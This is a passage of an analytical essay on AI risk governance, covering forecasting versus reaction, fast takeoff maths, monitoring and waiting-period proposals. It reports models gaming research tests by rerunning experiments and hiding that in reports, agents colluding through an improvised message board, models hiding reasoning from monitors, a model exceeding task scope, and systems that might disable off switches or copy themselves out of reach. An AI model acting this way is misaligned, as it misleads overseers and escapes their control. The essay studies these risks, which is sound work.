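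They object to restricting access mainly because it creates a single barrier. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no such bottleneck. If a government relies on keeping models scarce and neglects other defenses, one theft or one cheaper training method could defeat the policy. They accept that limiting access may still help in the short run.

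Relying on these defenses is risky because somebody has to build them before the shock. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the American government's record on building them underwhelming, so a government that gives up a leaky barrier may have little to put in its place. Partial success is also less reassuring when a single attack could kill millions. If there are 50 serious attempts and the defenses stop 98 percent of them, one is still likely to succeed.

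### What the two sides assume

The two sides disagree partly about how quickly AI will improve. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that most claims about what it can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try AI in less important jobs before trusting it with consequential decisions, so a model that took instructions too literally or broke laws would fail while the damage was still small.

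The two approaches also differ on whether a catastrophe would follow smaller failures of the same kind. If smaller failures come first, people can improve their defenses after each one. A misaligned model that behaved well until it had enough power would not give them that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it, partly with the help of AI. Researchers have recently found that models often recognize tests and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Both make deception harder to detect, though developers still catch a good deal of misbehavior.

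The two sides also disagree about whether to act on uncertain probabilities. In the example with lasting harm and a perfect test, releasing now is better only if the model has less than about a 4.3 percent chance of being harmful. A forecaster who puts that chance at 0.1 percent and one who puts it at 10 percent would give opposite advice. Bostrom says people must use their best current estimate, since they have nothing else. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecaster is right. In a later post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they contrast reacting nimbly to unforeseeable effects with "the false comfort of prediction".

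Finally, they weigh freedom differently. Bostrom would accept great sacrifices to avoid an existential disaster, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic government shouldn't base restrictions on beliefs that people can reasonably reject.

The two positions are compatible on many practical measures. Better DNA screening, early warning systems and whistleblower protection would help whether AI improves quickly or slowly. The positions conflict most directly over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously supporting open releases and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But a government that changes course can only stop future releases, not recall the models already published.

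### Where even weak prediction has to come first

Prediction has to cover any irreversible harm that one user or one copy of a model could cause. The clearest cases are help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, and the publication or theft of the weights of a model that can give such help. To be useful, a decision about these harms has to come before the model or the knowledge gets out, even if the forecast is poor.

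The developer doesn't always need to predict how often a failure will happen. It may be enough to know whether the model could give useful help with a dangerous task if somebody got past its safeguards. Testers can investigate this directly, and finding that the model could help is informative even if they can't say how many users will try. Failing to find the ability is less reassuring, because the testers may not have used the best method to elicit it.

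Dependence and gradual loss of control call for a different kind of foresight. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a technology that hospitals will use for thirty years, but a hospital can predict which abilities it would need to manage without the technology and keep those abilities in use. For slow changes, a government can decide beforehand what it will measure and what level will trigger action, because there may never be an alarming event to start that discussion.

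When harm could be irreversible and the tests are too weak, the developer can still limit what the model can do. Suppose a restricted version in the earlier example earns only 6 per period but can't cause the lasting harm. Releasing it immediately is worth

0.9 × (6 + 6) − 0.1 × 20 = 8.8

which is almost as much as waiting for a perfect test of the full model. Leaving out a dangerous ability or withholding certain tools could have this effect. Limiting access to selected organizations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, reduces the number of people who could misuse a model but leaves its abilities intact. All these measures require the developer to know which ability makes the lasting harm possible, and a filter that users can bypass doesn't count as removing it.

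If the developer doesn't know that, or can't remove the ability without making the model useless, it has to withhold the model. It also has to store the model securely, because a thief could still release it.

Withholding a model is much less effective if competitors carry on. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy proposals allow a developer to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. That is understandable commercially, but if every developer reserves the same right, the least careful one sets the standard. A company acting alone may gain only a few months before others have a similar model, but those months are useful if hospitals use them to repair their software, DNA suppliers improve their checks, or researchers develop a better test.

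## When AI capability grows faster than people can respond

The months a developer gains by withholding a model are less useful when AI improves faster. In a fast takeoff, AI capability rises so rapidly that people have little time to observe and correct mistakes. By the time they work out how to handle one model, a much stronger one may be running. The usual explanation of how a fast takeoff could happen is that AI takes over the work of improving AI.

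### How AI research could speed itself up

Developers make models more capable partly by using more computers and partly by finding methods that get more out of the computers they have. Suppose a model can find such methods by itself. A company runs 10,000 copies of it, and they discover how to get the same performance from half the computing power. The company can now run 20,000 copies on the same machines to look for the next improvement. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It could happen quickly because it doesn't require building new chip factories or power stations.

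Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the two effects using a number r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, and its effort grows in step with software efficiency, then each doubling of efficiency takes

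2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if r is greater than 1 and slow down if it is less. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18 years | almost 5 years |
| 1 | 3 years and 4 months | 4 months |
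| 1.2 | 2 years and 1 month | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 13 months | 5 days |

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. That range covers every row of the table. They guess that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 percent.

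Apart from r, the main uncertainty is how much AI research depends on computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers may spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on leading AI companies to estimate how easily extra research labor can replace computing power. One analysis suggested that labor can replace it quite easily, and another that labor can hardly replace it at all. If the second analysis is right, a takeoff driven by software alone would soon stall.

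### What a fast takeoff takes away from reaction

Thirty-eight days passed between OpenAI's alert about its agents on July 19, 2026, and its public report on the Hugging Face incident on August 26. In that time, the company stopped the tests, worked out what had happened and began to change its safeguards. At that pace, a company could complete nine such cycles one after another in a year, or two in three months. The cycle took 106 days if counted from the agents' first message to each other, which nobody acted on for weeks. At that slower pace, a company could complete three cycles in a year, and a single cycle would take more than three months.

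Developers repair many faults much faster than this. But at r = 1.2, the tenth doubling in the table leaves time for only one 38-day cycle, and at r = 2 the doubling would end within the first week of the investigation. If three years of progress happen in one, developers will have nine chances to correct mistakes instead of about 28.

The lessons from each cycle may also stop applying sooner. After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring of written reasoning, which made sense because its agents had written frankly about what they were doing. But AISI's tests showed that newer models can do much more of their reasoning without writing it down. If a developer's models improve that much between incidents, the safeguards it added after one may not work for the next.

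At worst, people would lose all ability to correct the system. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what AI does to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company with a working off switch has lost control if it always reaches the switch too late. A more capable system might also disable the switch, or copy itself to computers that its developer can't reach. Bowman's plan to catch and retrain misaligned models covers only systems of about human-expert ability, because stronger ones might evade every check.

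Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capability will soon grow faster than people can respond. He thinks that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in July but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a worry rather than a measurement, but it shows why speed matters. OpenAI could end the July incident because the agents still ran on its own machines, but nobody could switch off a botnet spread over millions of other people's computers.

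### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, gives the best-known argument that trial and error can't work for the most powerful systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues roughly that a misaligned system above some level of ability could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again, so developers can practice only on systems below that level. But he thinks some problems will probably first appear above it, because only there could a system realistically overpower the people who made it. He concludes that an alignment method untested under those conditions has to work on the "first critical try".

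Even slow progress would eventually cross the dangerous level, so the argument doesn't strictly depend on a fast takeoff. But Yudkowsky expects rapid gains, and thinks they could break many of the assumptions behind earlier safety methods at once.

The philosopher William MacAskill answered a later version of this argument in a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He sees little reason to expect sudden large leaps in ability. If models improve step by step, developers can study misalignment in systems too weak to do lasting damage and use those systems to help align the next ones. The first dangerous system would then be only slightly more capable than one they already knew well. MacAskill accepts that the steps may come quickly, and that AI might go from automating its own research to superintelligence within months or years.

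Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on a similar assumption. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call it "approximate continuity", meaning that capability won't jump far ahead of the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort. If this holds, the company can test its safeguards on existing models and adjust them as it goes. But capability can still grow very fast in calendar time if the inputs do. If AI agents multiply research effort eightfold in a year, that effort doubles three times, and a developer that needs a year to adjust to each doubling will fall behind. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that AI may have to do more of the safety work so that people can still notice and react to new problems.

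The two sides can agree that capability will rise smoothly and still disagree about whether behavior will change smoothly too. A misaligned model has a reason to behave well if it can tell that acting against people would fail, but that reason disappears once a slightly stronger version can tell it would succeed. If such models are likely, a small increase in capability could produce a large change in behavior, and good behavior in all the weaker systems would be poor evidence about the next one. MacAskill's reply works only if misaligned models usually reveal their misalignment before they can succeed.

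Researchers could test this in part. A developer could freeze a safeguard built for one generation of models, predict how well it will work on the next two or three, and publish the results. If the predictions kept coming true, that would support the idea that developers can learn from weaker systems how to make stronger ones safe. Researchers could also vary how likely a model thinks it is to get away with misbehavior. If misbehavior rose steadily with the apparent odds of success, they could extrapolate from the cases where those odds were low. If it stayed near zero until success looked almost certain, Yudkowsky's worry would look much more serious. But the results would be hard to interpret because models often recognize tests.

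The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents broke rules openly and clumsily, long before they could have done irreparable harm, as we would expect if MacAskill is right. But models are getting harder to monitor, so some lessons are already out of date. The evidence doesn't settle the question, because every model studied so far is presumably less capable than those Yudkowsky has in mind.

### How much AI research AI can do

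A takeoff of the kind in the table also requires AI that can do the research, and so far AI can do much of that work but not all of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could independently invent SDPO, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, but no internet access, and asked for a new technique that would beat a good existing one.

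On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also exaggerated their success by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Sol didn't mention the repeats in its final report.

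Newer models did better, but SDPO was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, and still fell short of the original. This suggests that carrying out an idea, and not just having one, is difficult for these models. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

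A different kind of test gave a similar result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. The post warns that the more common tests, which a computer can grade, reveal little about how agents would do at research in which nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like.

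Progress has been very fast on tasks with clear answers. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites measurements by METR, which rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The longest tasks that models complete about half the time grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, more than ten doublings in roughly four years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for a predictive strategy, which depends on knowing when a model has crossed a capability threshold.

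People inside the companies describe an acceleration that the tests don't fully show. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that he expected capabilities to rise much faster than before. Both can see work that outsiders can't, but their companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful. Google's formal assessment is more cautious. According to FutureSearch, Google says Gemini 4 Argon has not yet reached either of the company's thresholds for automated AI research.

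These reports are compatible, because AI can speed up research a great deal without fully automating it. If AI cut the time for four fifths of the work to almost nothing and the rest took as long as before, research would go five times as fast. A year's worth of progress would then take 73 days, which is less than two of OpenAI's 38-day cycles. The most extreme takeoffs might require full automation, but people could struggle to react in time well before that.

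No single test can show how large the remaining fifth is, so Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current models automate each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings every few months would show whether the slow tasks are disappearing, which is probably the best available warning that the pace is about to change.

### AI defenders

If AI speeds up attacks and accidents, it may also speed up the response. Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyze the break-in faster, and automated monitors already read far more reasoning than any human team could. According to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), OpenAI expects future models to do most of its safety work, including defending against other models. OpenAI is also building systems in which its models constantly attack its defenses to find weaknesses.

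OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. Defenders can use this period to find and repair flaws before the same skills become widely available, which is a good reason to give them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But the time a company has to respond shrinks in proportion to the doubling time of the harm, so if AI halves both that doubling time and the time the company takes to respond, the defender is no better off than before.

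The more basic difficulty is that a defender may have the same faults as the system it watches. In July, agents with separate tasks began working together through an improvised message board, and a monitor running the same model might have joined them instead of reporting them. Suppose that 10 percent of attacks exploit a blind spot shared by every copy of a model, and that one copy catches 90 percent of the rest. About 19 percent of attacks then get through. Using three copies whose other misses are independent reduces this to about 10 percent, but adding more copies can't bring it below 10 percent.

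A company can use another developer's model as the defender, or an older model that has behaved well for a long time. Another developer's model probably has some different weaknesses, though companies train on much the same text with similar methods. An older model is easier to trust but easier to outwit, and the faster capability grows, the sooner it falls behind. Carlucci and colleagues warn that ordinary changes can gradually weaken a defender's independence from the models it monitors, for example if a company retrains its monitors on data that those models helped to produce.

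Someone also has to check the AI defenders' work. The models in Epoch's test made useless methods look successful, and Owen and Bye had to go through every result. A model that did this in safety research could report that a new safeguard worked when it didn't. If people check every finding, the research can go only as fast as they can read, but skipping the checks means trusting a system before establishing that it is reliable. AI defenders are therefore most useful for work that people can check quickly. For example, a person can confirm in minutes that a flaw in a program is real, even if a model took a week to find it.

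Defense also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company in a close race will be tempted to use that extra computing power for research instead.

### Waiting periods

Developers could also slow AI down to give people more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the most advanced AI. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. As worded, the rule would still let the company test the model and use it for safety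 research during that time.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may get longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table adds to these estimates the number of 38-day correction cycles that would fit into each wait.

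| Wait | 38-day cycles | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.4 | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 1.6 to 2.4 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than its predecessor did, the old one achieves in 60 days what the new one would have achieved in 50, so a 60-day wait delays progress by only ten days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their results agree with Lifland's partly because both analyses used the same simulation, and Lifland says the estimates are very uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and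 apply to every small improvement. A company that could avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps would slow down even less.

The total delay alone somewhat understates the proposal's value. A 60-day wait would guarantee time for at least one full correction cycle before each new model could start work on its successor, however fast the research was going. A fault found during the wait would not pass into the next generation through the new model's own work. A 14-day wait would be too short because it covers little more than a third of a correction cycle.

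### Who would slow down first

A company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, although no single company is in a position to slow down alone. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026, was written to address this problem. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signers from leading AI companies on the first day.

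According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. It doesn't call for a slowdown now, so it asks for less than its title suggests. Developing the tools first is sensible, because a company or country will slow down more readily if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. But the tools may take years to build, and the signers are worried about a change that could come sooner.

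OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. On August 7, it paused the work on its Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's wider slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in September the company decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

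OpenAI was acting partly on prediction, since it did not yet know whether Astra had reached the threshold. The episode shows that a leading company can pause when its own rules require it. But the pause was short and partial, and GPT-6 Astra was public by early October. People outside the company could not check what the extra security work had achieved, and some suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and evaluators with such access could at least establish whether a pause is real.

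Other critics want a complete stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a decisive level of capability, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

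Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. In the meantime, he prefers limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research, which would also slow their work with older models.

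Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an agreement is necessary. But the proposed wait looks too short even by Amodei's estimate. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, waiting 60 days after each new model gains about four months. If the gain grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require waiting almost six months after each model.
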